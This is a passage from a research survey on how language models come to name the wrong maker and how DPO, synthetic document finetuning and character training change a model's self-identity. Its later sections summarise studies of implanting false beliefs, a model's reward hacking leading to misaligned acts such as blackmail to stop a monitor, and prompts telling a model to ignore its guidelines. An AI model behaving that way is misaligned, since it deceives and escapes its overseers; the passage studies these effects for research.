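Names can also come from ordinary web text, because a model that has learned to write as "an AI assistant" may give the name of a typical one. A commenter on the earlier survey recalled that models trained on text from before 2022, with no name in their fine-tuning data, used to claim to be Siri or Alexa. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that models tend to attribute high-quality text to GPT and Claude, which could make those names likely defaults.

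Web text explains the language pattern better than distillation does. When Claude Opus 4.8 named the wrong maker in ZenMux's data, it most often named DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was least accurate in French, most often named the French company Mistral. Tencent's model sometimes named Yandex, which is Russian, or Naver, which is Korean. Tencent is unlikely to have distilled models from all these companies. It is much more likely that the models give names that are common in each language's web text.

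Thin identity training would explain why a model fails to give the right name, but not which wrong name it gives, so it can be true alongside either of the other explanations. The iFlytek model Spark had once seemed to say that OpenAI developed it, but by the time Li and colleagues tested it, it answered every identity question correctly with the same fixed introduction. Thin training does not always lead a model to name another maker, though. Models from inclusionAI almost never did so, but gave no usable identity in 70 per cent of ZenMux's answers.

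Many developers have trained their models not to say "I am ChatGPT". If such a model still misidentifies itself, it may use a name it wasn't trained to avoid, such as Claude. A model's claim to be Claude is therefore weaker evidence that it was distilled from Claude.

Controlled training could separate these causes. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on Claude's answers with every mention of Claude and Anthropic removed, a second copy on the same answers with the names left in, and a third on answers written by people. If only the second copy called itself Claude, the names in the answers would be the cause. If all three did, the name must have come from pretraining, and the base model should also produce it when asked to continue a conversation with an unnamed assistant. Adding identity examples in Korean alone would then test the effect of sparse identity training. If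 the errors stopped in Korean but continued in Russian, the model would have learned its name separately in each language.

The training data of released models are mostly secret, but Parikh's one-word answers offer a way to check the models' origins without relying on self-description. By this measure, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, and Qwen3 235B are each other's closest match. This is reason to suspect a common origin but doesn't prove one. If Kimi's answers were no closer to Claude's than to those of other leading models, its use of Claude's name would look more like a name it had picked up than a sign of common origin.

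## What preference training changes inside the model

When a renamed model stops giving its old name, training may have overwritten what the model had stored about its identity, or it may have left that knowledge in place and only made the old name a less likely answer. The model answers "Who are you?" the same way in both cases. But in the second case, it could still draw on its old identity when asked about its maker, or go back to the old name in an unusual context.

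No published study appears to have examined a model's internals before and after a name change. The closest study tracks statements such as "I am an AI" through the training of a single model. Other studies have examined the internals of models trained on toxic language, conflicts between a prompt and memory, favourite words and bad advice, but their results apply to names only by analogy.

### A shift along one direction

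The last layer of a language model produces a hidden state $h$. For every token $t$ in the vocabulary, the output layer holds a list of numbers of the same length, $e_t$. The token's score is the dot product $h\cdot e_t$, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The scores give the probabilities:

$$\log \pi(t\mid x) = h\cdot e_t - \log\sum_s \exp(h\cdot e_s)$$

The second term is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them. For the choice between "Deep" and "Qwen" after "I am",

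$$\log \pi(\text{Deep}\mid x)-\log \pi(\text{Qwen}\mid x)=h\cdot v,\qquad v=e_{\text{Deep}}-e_{\text{Qwen}}$$

The gap between the two names depends only on the hidden state's component along $v$. If the lists $e_t$ stay fixed, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to $h$ for this one choice is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,v$, so training pushes the state only along $v$.

Suppose the gap starts at −8, as in the earlier DPO example, and that $v\cdot v=4$. Adding $2v$ to the state raises the gap by 8, which makes the two names equally likely. Adding slightly more of $v$ makes the new name more likely. Anything the state encodes at right angles to $v$ stays the same, which could include everything about the maker. The model would then give the new name even though its earlier layers still retrieved the old one.

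In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO in general works this way and teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe". They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on two public sets of human preferences and measured how training shifted its final hidden state on new prompts. Each shift was nearly parallel to the average shift, with a cosine in the high 0.9s. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's hidden state made the model behave almost as it had before training.

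That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The equation holds for any model with this kind of output layer, however it was trained. Even if training had thoroughly rewritten a model's self-knowledge, its final state would still have to lie further along $v$ for it to say "Deep". A shift in the final state therefore doesn't show whether the model's self-knowledge changed. Raina and colleagues measured qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness, and did not test whether a belief had changed.

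### Where the simple picture stops

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) describes two limits of the derivation. It is exact only at the token where the two answers first differ. After "Deep", the model still has to choose "Qwen" over, say, the "Seek" of "DeepSeek", and that choice has its own direction. The direction also varies with the pair of tokens, so using a single direction for a whole dataset is an approximation. The approximation is probably better for the Deep Qwen pairs than for ordinary preference data, because nearly all the Deep Qwen pairs contrast the same two names.

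Averaging can also hide variation between examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines steering, or adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden states while it runs. If the differences for individual examples point in different directions, their average represents the behaviour poorly, and steering with it is unreliable.

A change along one direction can still have broad effects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) takes the average shift that narrow fine-tuning causes in a model's states and uses it as a steering vector. This can produce harmful behaviour well outside the subject of the training. A renamed model could likewise change along only one direction and still answer many unrelated questions differently.

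The weights that DPO adjusts need not be near the output. Raina and colleagues found the clearest one-directional pattern in the upper layers, but *Alignment may be localized*, a LessWrong summary of experiments, reports that the effect of preference training in at least one model was concentrated in a few middle layers.

### Toxic language that remained in the weights

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that DPO can leave old behaviour intact. The paper traces how DPO reduced toxicity in GPT2-medium, which was already an old and small model at the time.

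The researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's hidden states, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, and it was right 94 per cent of the time. They then used the direction it had learned to find the parts of the network that promote toxic words. Each MLP layer in this model has 4,096 slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the slot is active, and a value vector, which the slot then adds to the hidden state. Some of the value vectors closest to the probe's direction clearly promoted swear words and insults.

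Lee and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet training hardly changed the toxic value vectors or the rest of the weights. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that kept the hidden state away from the region where the toxic value vectors become active.

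To confirm this, they multiplied the keys of just seven toxic slots by ten, so that the slots activated more easily. The toxicity score rose back to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the model predicted ordinary text just as well as before. The trained model had kept the ability to write toxic text and was bypassing it.

If name training works the same way, the associations that produce "Qwen" remain in the weights, and a small change elsewhere could reactivate them. But toxicity can appear in almost any sentence, while a model gives its name in response to only a few kinds of question. GPT2-medium may also have seen far more swearing in its pretraining text than a chat model sees mentions of its own name. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes stayed small because DPO penalises moving far from the original model, so a run with a low $\beta$ might disturb the old associations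 more.

### Choosing between the prompt and memory

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a passage that contradicted a fact it had learned, so that it had two answers available, and checked whether it answered from the passage or from memory. DPO on 4,500 pairs made it follow the passage much more often.

Before any training, the researchers took the original model's average hidden state when it followed the passage and subtracted its average when it followed memory. If DPO mainly strengthens an existing tendency, adding the resulting direction to the original model should reproduce part of the effect. They tested this on 137 questions that the original model could answer from memory.

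| Model | Followed the passage (%) | Share of DPO's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7 | 0 |
| Original, steered at a moderate strength | 56.9 | 35 |
| Original, steered at the best strength | 58.4 | 40 |
| Trained with DPO | 75.9 | 100 |

Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The 40 per cent figure comes from a strength that changed the model's other predictions more than Gupta and Gupta's limit allowed, so 35 per cent is the fairer number. Either way, this direction alone explains less than half of DPO's gain.

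Subtracting the direction from the DPO model had a larger effect. The model then followed the passage in 42.5 per cent of cases, compared with 70.1 per cent when a random vector was subtracted instead. Part of the drop came from answers that committed to neither source. Subtracting the direction from a version trained with SFT also removed nearly all of that version's gain, so preference training is not the only method that relies on an existing direction.

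The old facts also survived when DPO taught the model which source to use. Without the passage, the DPO model answered 134 of 500 questions correctly from memory, almost as many as the original model's 137.

This gives some support to the view that training leaves old self-knowledge in place, but the comparison with identity edits is weak. The DPO pairs always included a passage, so they never penalised the remembered answer when there was no passage, whereas an identity edit penalises "Qwen" as an answer to the plain question. The model also can't copy its new name from a passage. Before training, it probably has no direction for being Deep Qwen, although it may well have one for being Claude, so training it to use a famous name could reuse more of what it already has. Gupta and Gupta caution that one stable direction cannot rule out new computation in places they did not measure.

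### Statements about the self, stage by stage

Šekrst's study of OLMo 2 1B is the only one of these that concerns what a model says about itself. Ai2 released the model after each stage of training, so researchers can see what each stage contributed.

One test gives the model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compares the probabilities of six possible next words. The base model gives "access" 96 per cent of the probability and "feelings" 0.1 per cent. After SFT, "feelings" and "access" each have about 24 per cent, and "opinions" has 30 per cent. DPO then changes these probabilities very little. The test measures how likely the model is to produce a phrase and doesn't directly measure what the model believes.

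Another test covers ten subjects, including consciousness, pain and fear of being shut down, along with two controls, such as whether the model is made of parameters. It presents each in five ways, with 25 answers for each combination. The figures below are percentages. "Claims" are answers to the direct question that affirm the property. A program identified them from wording such as "yes" or "I feel". Chat markers are hidden tokens that show whose turn it is to speak, and the base model does not use them.

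| Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says in the first person that it is an AI, with chat markers | – | 31.1 | 33.5 | 33.8 |
| The same, without chat markers | 1.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Claims, with chat markers | – | 25.2 | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| Claims, without chat markers | 30.0 | 27.2 | 26.0 | 32.4 |

SFT taught the model to speak as an AI, and DPO then halved the claims when chat markers identified the model as the assistant. Without those markers, DPO had almost no effect on the claims, and the released model made them about as often as the base model did. Chat-trained models rarely receive text without the markers, so some of the difference may come from the unfamiliar input.

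When Šekrst told the model to ignore its guidelines on discussing its own consciousness and answer plainly whether it was conscious, it said yes in 3 of 25 answers after SFT and in 19 of 25 in the released version. Without that instruction, the released version said yes only twice. With so few answers, the true rates under that instruction could be anywhere from 4 to 30 per cent after SFT and from 57 to 89 per cent in the released version.

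The later stages seem to have made the model more likely to say yes, rather than bringing back a suppressed belief. The SFT version had rarely given that answer to the same request, so the later stages had little to suppress. One possible reason for the change is that the request implies that the guidelines stop the model from claiming to be conscious, and a model trained to please will go along with that. The change cannot be attributed to DPO, because the released version had a further round of reinforcement learning and Šekrst gives no figure for this question after DPO but before that round.

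A renamed model can be tested by removing the chat markers. If Deep Qwen calls itself Qwen again when given the same conversation as plain text, the new name depends on the chat format. But this is a small model, and the questions were about inner life, a topic on which its pretraining text contains many human answers. A chat model's old name may have no such support outside the chat format.

### Effects beyond the trained answer

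Other experiments suggest that preference training can affect more than word choice. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked inside Qwen3-8B for a signal of whether things are going well. They wrote conversations in which an assistant has to guess a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and compared the model's internal states before and after the text satisfied the rule. This gave them a direction in those states that also tracked confidence in other tasks. Shifting the states along this direction made the model reconsider its mathematics less often and write code with fewer comments.

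Fifty copies of the model were then trained with DPO, each to pick one favourite word from a short list. After training, the copies picked their favourite 88 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent. The favourite also had the highest internal value of the words on the list in 36.2 per cent of trials, up from 21 per cent before training. This rate rose in 44 of the 50 copies.

The DPO loss does not include this internal value. In ordinary sentences that were not in the training data, the value also rose about 25 times as much for the favourite word as for other words. When Jiang and colleagues asked the copies to use their favourite word in variable names, the copies wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as if they were more confident. Copies trained to avoid a word did the opposite. A shift between two output words would not obviously have produced any of these effects.

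Still, the model's choice often didn't match the internal values. The trained copies picked their favourite in most trials, but in nearly two-thirds of trials another word had the higher value. Training also hardly changed the favourite's value at the point where it appeared in the user's message, so the model had not simply learned to rate the word higher. Similarly, a model trained to say "I am Deep Qwen" might become more confident after saying it. That would be an internal effect of the edit, but confidence in a rewarded answer is different from using the answer as a fact about oneself.

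How far an effect spreads may depend on which layers training changes. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers with a particular trait, such as unsafe medical advice. They then measured how often the trait appeared in answers on the training subject and on other subjects.

The two rates followed a straight line once each was converted to a position on a bell curve, where 16 per cent becomes −1, 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. The slope of the line measures how strongly the trait spreads. Training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, and training only the last three gave 0.37. If unsafe medical answers rose from 50 to 84 per cent, unsafe do-it-yourself answers that started at 16 per cent would rise to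 about 36 per cent with the first slope and 26 per cent with the second.

Training the last layers gave a lower slope for unsafe advice in all ten pairs of subjects. Common ways of restraining training, such as LoRA and a penalty on large weights, made much less difference. But sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers were trained. The depth of the change therefore matters for some traits but not others, and nobody has tested whether it matters for a model's name.

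If training affects a model's name the way it affects unsafe advice, training only the last layers should change the model's answer to "Who are you?" with little effect on its other answers about itself. Shi's work on ordinary facts makes this plausible, because the fine-tuned models learned to say "Japan" while their internal state for "her country" stayed far from Japan. This would suit a developer who wants to change only the name, but getting the model to reason from its new name would require changing earlier layers.

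### A test for a renamed model

A probe could show which identity a renamed model uses internally, much as truth probes test whether a model has absorbed an implanted fact. Researchers could use DPO to rename a Qwen model "Birch", training it on pairs that differ only in the name. "Deep Qwen" would be a poor choice because it contains the old name. The model would need to be large enough to answer simple two-hop questions about itself. A comparison copy, trained on pairs that rename some other chatbot, would show how DPO changes the hidden states when the model's own name is not involved.

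The probe has to detect who the model is answering as, which is harder than detecting which names are in the text. Researchers could use system prompts to give the original model different identities, including Qwen, Claude and Birch, and then ask questions such as "How many letters are in your name?". At each layer, they would train a probe to predict the assigned identity from the hidden state just before the answer. Half of the conversations should mention a different assistant, so that the probe cannot succeed by spotting a name. The probe should also do much better than one trained on shuffled labels, and it should classify the original model as Qwen when there is no system prompt.

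The researchers would then apply the probe to the renamed model, again without a system prompt. If the probe still detects Qwen in the middle layers and Birch only in the last few, the edit has probably changed the output and left the old identity in place. If it detects Birch in the middle layers too, the change goes deeper than the output.

A probe can pick up information that a model no longer uses, so the next step is to intervene. Where the probe still detects Qwen in the middle layers, the researchers would replace that part of the state with the one for Birch. If the model previously gave the wrong first letter for its new name and now gives the right one, it had been working from the old identity. The researchers could also check that training shifted the state in a similar direction for each question, then subtract the average shift. If the model answers "Qwen" again, and random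 vectors of the same size do not have this effect, the old name was still available.

Even then, the model might retain the old name only as a word. A second probe, trained in the same way to detect the maker, would show whether the rest of the old identity also survived. If the probes detect Birch as the name and still detect Alibaba Cloud as the maker in the same layers, the model stores the two separately enough for training to change one without the other. If both have changed, then changing the name also changed the maker, even though both answers in every preference pair gave the same maker.

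## Training methods that carry a change further

Preference pairs that differ only in a name give a model very little information it could use to answer questions about its maker or history. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) provides far more, because it trains the model on thousands of generated documents written as if a chosen claim were true. Researchers have mostly used SDF to implant facts about the outside world, but their results indicate how much training material a developer would need for a new identity to change the model's other beliefs about itself.

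### From one claim to 40,000 documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts, such as the claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They started from a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasoning and likely consequences, so it can answer questions that the claim alone leaves open. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the year might have a different length, or some mechanism might keep it the same, and the description can specify which. The sentence "I am Deep Qwen" similarly leaves open who made the model.

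A language model then turns the description into documents. It lists document types, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and proposes specific documents of each type. It then writes each document, criticises it and revises it. One round of revision strengthened the resulting beliefs, but a second round did not help. The documents average about 500 tokens, so a set of 40,000 contains about 20 million tokens. Generating one set cost about 80 dollars with Claude Haiku 3.5.

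Slocum and colleagues mix these documents with 40,000 pages of ordinary web text and train the model with LoRA to predict the next token, as in pretraining. Each synthetic document begins with a short marker, which the model sees but does not learn to produce. This lets the model learn the content but bring it up mainly after the marker. Without the web text and the marker, the models mentioned the implanted fact where it didn't belong. For example, a question about careers in health policy could prompt a remark about a drug whose approval the training had misrepresented. Even with both precautions, the models brought up the implanted fact somewhat more often than the original model did. The same problem could make a renamed model mention its new name in unrelated answers, much as the model trained on Hitler's biography brought up Hitler.

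### Twenty-four false facts

The main experiments covered 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious: contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle: sounds plausible but is technically wrong | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| False event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | In 2022, the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf |
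| False event after the cutoff | 5 | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

Slocum and colleagues implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts for each fact and kept the most convincing one. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, is designed to confine each change to directions the model's other stored facts don't use. It replaces one object with another, so they had to break each fact's description into many single-sentence edits.

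To test generality, the researchers used three kinds of question that depend on the fact without asking about it. For the cake fact, a model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. A judge model classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the true one, and they left out ambiguous answers.

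Both prompted models and SDF models used most of the implanted facts in these tasks, but did worse on the egregious ones. One SDF model had learned that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. It built this into a trading algorithm and cited it when estimating the tuition income of graduate programmes in finance. The version edited with AlphaEdit gave an ordinary estimate.

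AlphaEdit did poorly overall, but the comparison used it for a task it wasn't designed for. The model can't connect an edit with the others if it contains too little context, and if it contains too much, the method attaches the new fact to a whole phrase instead of a subject. A new name is short enough to suit AlphaEdit, but an account of who built the model and from what is too long.

The beliefs also carried over to other languages. Although the documents were all in English, the models gave answers that matched the false claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Released models are much less consistent across languages about their own names, so SDF might help a developer whose model gives the right name only in English.

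### What happened when the models met a challenge

Prompting and SDF produced clearly different results once the implanted claim was questioned. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues implanted the false claim that the amendment had narrowly passed. They then told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model gave the true result. In a debate with another language model, the SDF model defended its answer by citing high turnout in rural counties, a detail from its training documents.

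Longer reasoning made little difference. With six facts implanted in Qwen3-32B, the researchers had the model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions. The model switched between the false claim and the true one, in either direction, in at most 10 per cent of cases.

Evidence in the conversation had more effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the true fact, the SDF models often abandoned the false one. The original model also shifted toward the falsehood when search results supported it, so part of the effect comes from the models' general tendency to accept search results. A renamed model that can browse the web might likewise go back to its old identity after reading its original developer's page.

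To compare the models' internal states, the researchers trained a truth probe on 200 true and false statements about categories, such as whether an airline is a company. They then checked whether the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. It usually did for models trained with SDF, except with the egregious facts, but it also usually did for prompted models. Since prompted models drop the claim when challenged, passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

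A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The researchers trained a probe to separate the false statements from the true ones, then tested it on facts it hadn't seen. It caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers caution that the model may still believe a claim the probe detects as false. The probe may have picked up on words such as "surprising", which the synthetic documents used far more often than web text does.

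The results for events after the cutoff also need careful interpretation, because SDF had little to change in the model's beliefs. The true events were often surprising, so the original model already assigned many of the false versions a higher probability.

### Why variety helped and basic knowledge resisted

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Variety barely affected answers to direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on questions about the claim's consequences. The researchers conclude that variety forces a model to integrate the claim into what it already knows.

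A simpler explanation is that the trained model may recall consequences it has read instead of deriving them. A language model that writes bakery manuals, oven reviews and safety leaflets will spell out many consequences of baking at 450°F that paraphrases of one description leave out. Both explanations predict that varied documents help, so the experiment can't separate them.

Attributing the claim to famous institutions instead of invented experts, or to no one at all, had almost no effect. Documents worked better when they agreed with the description and stated the claim plainly. Except for the egregious facts, SDF worked about as well even when every document opened with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false.

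Egregious facts were the hardest to implant. Across the 24 facts, the original model's probability for the false answer predicted fairly well how deeply SDF would implant it, with $r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests (1 would be perfect prediction). A likely reason is that a claim such as the inverse cube law conflicts with much of the model's other knowledge, which remains available when something prompts the model to look for errors. The model trained on that law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

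These facts also needed a larger number of different documents. One was about a supposedly widespread programming comment that tells reviewers to ignore the code below it. Belief in this claim fell from 80 to 50 per cent when training repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

A belief that influences many answers doesn't require a large change to the model's weights. LoRA adapters of rank 1, the smallest size, produced strong beliefs after ten passes through the documents.

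### Believing and playing along

One change to the training kept the model from believing the false claims at all. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose system prompt said the claims were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role, but not how it ordinarily answers. Training a model under the instruction "Pretend you are Deep Qwen" might have a similarly shallow effect.

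Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) report a related result from prompting in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, and found it hard to get the model to drop this identity without strong counterevidence or something close to a jailbreak. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the plain statement probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. But a model that gives such statements special authority would behave the same way, so Gemini may instead have been obeying the prompt.

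High-stakes questions can help distinguish belief from pretence. Slocum and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. For subtle facts and false events before the cutoff, a model told to pretend gave the false answer much less often than an SDF model did. To test a renamed model, a user could report a dangerous fault and ask which company to alert. If the model names its new maker in casual conversation but its old one in this test, it was probably pretending when it named the new one.

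*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tries to implant beliefs as deeply as SDF does, without a separate training run for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many different false facts, putting each document's fact in a special tag before it, so that the model would believe any new fact placed in the tag. When asked simple questions about facts absent from training, the model answered as if they were true, without mentioning the prompt, in 65 per cent of cases after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000, compared with 9 per cent for the original model.

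When a user asked the model to reconsider and then claimed that authoritative sources contradicted it, the model gave up these beliefs more often than one trained with ordinary SDF on only the fact in question. Reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the tag improved the results, but it could have just taught the model to stop naming its source. Training on many facts with the tag did, however, preserve most of the models' ability to tell real people and places from invented ones, which training on a single fact damaged.

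Sutradhar and Roger measured only whether the model's behaviour changed, so they don't claim that it believes facts about its own situation, such as whether it is in a test. The same caution applies to a tag that gives a model a new name and maker.

### A belief that did not affect later training

Passing the tests for belief may still not be enough. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used SDF to change how a model would respond to later training. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. Learning to reward hack can lead to emergent misalignment. A system prompt saying that such hacks are acceptable during training can prevent the misalignment, and Jose and Stastny asked whether training the model on documents beforehand could have the same effect.

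Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The documents contained about 200 million tokens, ten times as many as in Slocum and colleagues' main runs. The model then described reward hacking favourably, applied this view in related tasks and defended it in debate.

Jose and Stastny then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose incorrect tests rewarded cheating. They scored the models on ten measures of misalignment, such as whether they would frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.36 in the five runs without the documents, and between 0.37 and 0.55 in the four runs with them. The documents made the misalignment worse, even though the model appeared to believe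 them.

A second experiment had the intended effect. About 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, the model justified its ethical choices by their consequences much more often. Neither the documents alone nor the reinforcement learning alone produced a comparable change. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF at this scale can create a new association but has trouble overriding an old one, in this case the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. They tested only one model on one set of tasks, and they acknowledge that the distinction between new and old associations is a simplification.

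Linking a renamed model's new name, "Deep Qwen", to a company resembles the successful experiment because the name is new. But the assistant may already have a strong link to Alibaba Cloud, which training would have to override to change its belief about who made it. Researchers could test which link is stronger by further training the renamed model to believe that Alibaba Cloud's assistants always end their answers with a proverb. If the model began ending its own answers this way, it would still be treating Alibaba Cloud as its maker, whatever it said when asked who made it.

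Training a model on documents about itself can influence its behaviour. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, but didn't demonstrate it, could make the behaviour more or less common. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave. Two models trained on documents about different specifications adopted different values after identical further training.

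### Training a character on its own reflections

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) combined preference training with training on text that the model wrote about itself. They gave each of 11 personalities, such as sarcastic, loving or malicious, to three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

Each personality starts as a list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model uses the list to answer prompts in character, and its answers become the chosen answers for DPO. The rejected answers come from the model in training, which answers the same prompts without the list. Unlike the answers in the Deep Qwen pairs, the two answers differ throughout, so the model can learn the new character from the whole answer.

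After DPO, the model generates 12,000 transcripts. In 10,000 of them, it responds to prompts that ask it to reflect, such as by writing an encyclopedia-style biography of itself. In each of the other 2,000, it holds a ten-turn conversation with a copy of itself. A final round of SFT trains it on these transcripts.

Training a model to have a new character can change its account of old facts about itself. In one biography, Llama, trained to be relaxed, kept its name but explained it as short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The list of statements did not redefine the name, so the model had made up an origin to suit its personality. If such a transcript goes into the final training, the model learns the false origin too. A developer using this method for a new identity would need to check the biographies against the model's real history.

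To test whether the personalities would persist, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role and answer as their real selves. They added each of eight wordings of this instruction to 500 prompts. A separate classifier then predicted the intended personality from each answer. Personalities set by a system prompt often disappeared. Those set by adding a vector to the model's internal states persisted well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuned personalities persisted best on average, and training on the reflections made them more robust still.

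In another test, the original model answered a prompt in its usual style, and the fine-tuned model then replied when the user said "Tell me more". The table shows how well the classifier recognised the personality in the second answer, measured by F1 score. This combines the share of cases the classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
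|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and the model's own transcripts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The reflections may have helped because they made the character more detailed. But 2,000 of the transcripts are long conversations, so some of the gain could come from practice at staying in character over several turns.

The training also discouraged traits that the lists didn't mention. For example, the loving and ethical characters became less inclined to be arrogant. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the lists. But the larger model's answers would already have been free of arrogance, so the models could have learned this directly from the training examples.

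The training also had side effects. Maiya and colleagues report notable losses of ability only for the malicious character, but their figures show that Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 per cent to 47.9 for the ethical character and 47.4 for the loving one. The classifier detects a manner of speaking, and a model can keep a sarcastic tone under pressure no matter who it says made it.

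### Training on the consequences themselves

Another approach is to work out what follows from a new fact and train on the results. ChainEdit does this with rules from a database. Deductive closure training, introduced by Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), uses the language model itself. Given a trusted statement, the model generates others that follow from it or contradict it. It estimates how likely each one is to be true, and the method selects the most probable set of mutually consistent statements. The model is then fine-tuned on that set.

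Models reason better in writing than when they have to combine facts from memory, so this method trains a model on inferences it has written out. Given "Harrow, a firm in Toronto, makes Deep Qwen", a model can easily write that Deep Qwen comes from Canada. After training on that sentence, it no longer needs to make the inference when someone asks.

Mistaken inferences also become part of the training. If the model wrongly infers that Deep Qwen can read images because some other Qwen models can, and no other statement contradicts this, fine-tuning may make this a lasting belief. The result also depends on which statements are trusted. If the model's old belief about its maker is trusted as much as the new statement, the most consistent set of statements may leave out the new one.

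### What documents about Deep Qwen would have to state

Someone has to decide whether Deep Qwen is a renamed model, a derivative or a different model before anyone writes documents for it. A derivative needs the most explanation. Suppose Harrow, the invented Toronto firm, built Deep Qwen by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct.

| Subject | What the documents should state | Likely error if they don't |
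|---|---|---|
| Maker | Harrow fine-tuned and maintains Deep Qwen. Alibaba Cloud pretrained the original model | It names only Alibaba Cloud, or credits Harrow with all the work |
| Lineage | Deep Qwen comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which still exists under its own name | It denies any connection with Qwen, or claims to be the same product |
| Abilities | Deep Qwen has about half a billion weights and handles only text, like the original | It claims the abilities of larger or multimodal Qwen models |
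| History | Harrow added a small amount of training and no recent news, so the knowledge cutoff is unchanged | It invents a new cutoff or says that Harrow trained it from scratch |
| Speaker | The assistant in this conversation is Deep Qwen | It knows about Deep Qwen but doesn't apply the facts to itself |

The last row of the table is the hardest to cover with ordinary documents. A news article can describe Deep Qwen in detail without teaching the model to connect the description with "I". Similarly, GPT-3 could recite the description of an invented chatbot, Pangolin, but seldom used that description. Conversations in which the assistant calls itself Deep Qwen would supply the connection. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic conversations could implant facts as well as documents did when the model learned to predict both the user's text and the assistant's. The usual practice of training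 only on the assistant's text worked less well.

Their other results suggest that every document in the set should state the same account plainly, and that none should present the new name as surprising. The smallest models in their tests had about a billion weights, twice as many as Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and larger models believed the implanted facts at least as strongly. A developer might therefore get a better result with a larger Qwen model.

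### Separating inference from coverage

As with ChainEdit, a model trained on all of these documents could give every answer in the table correctly without making any inferences. A developer may want exactly that, and the Marin Community takes the same approach with its identity data, but this approach makes test scores harder to interpret.

Suppose researchers write 20 questions about the consequences of the new identity. A model trained on documents that answer all 20 gets every one right. A model trained on documents that answer only ten gets nine of those right and seven of the other ten. The first model scores higher, but only the second model's results are evidence of inference, because seven of its correct answers were not in its training documents.

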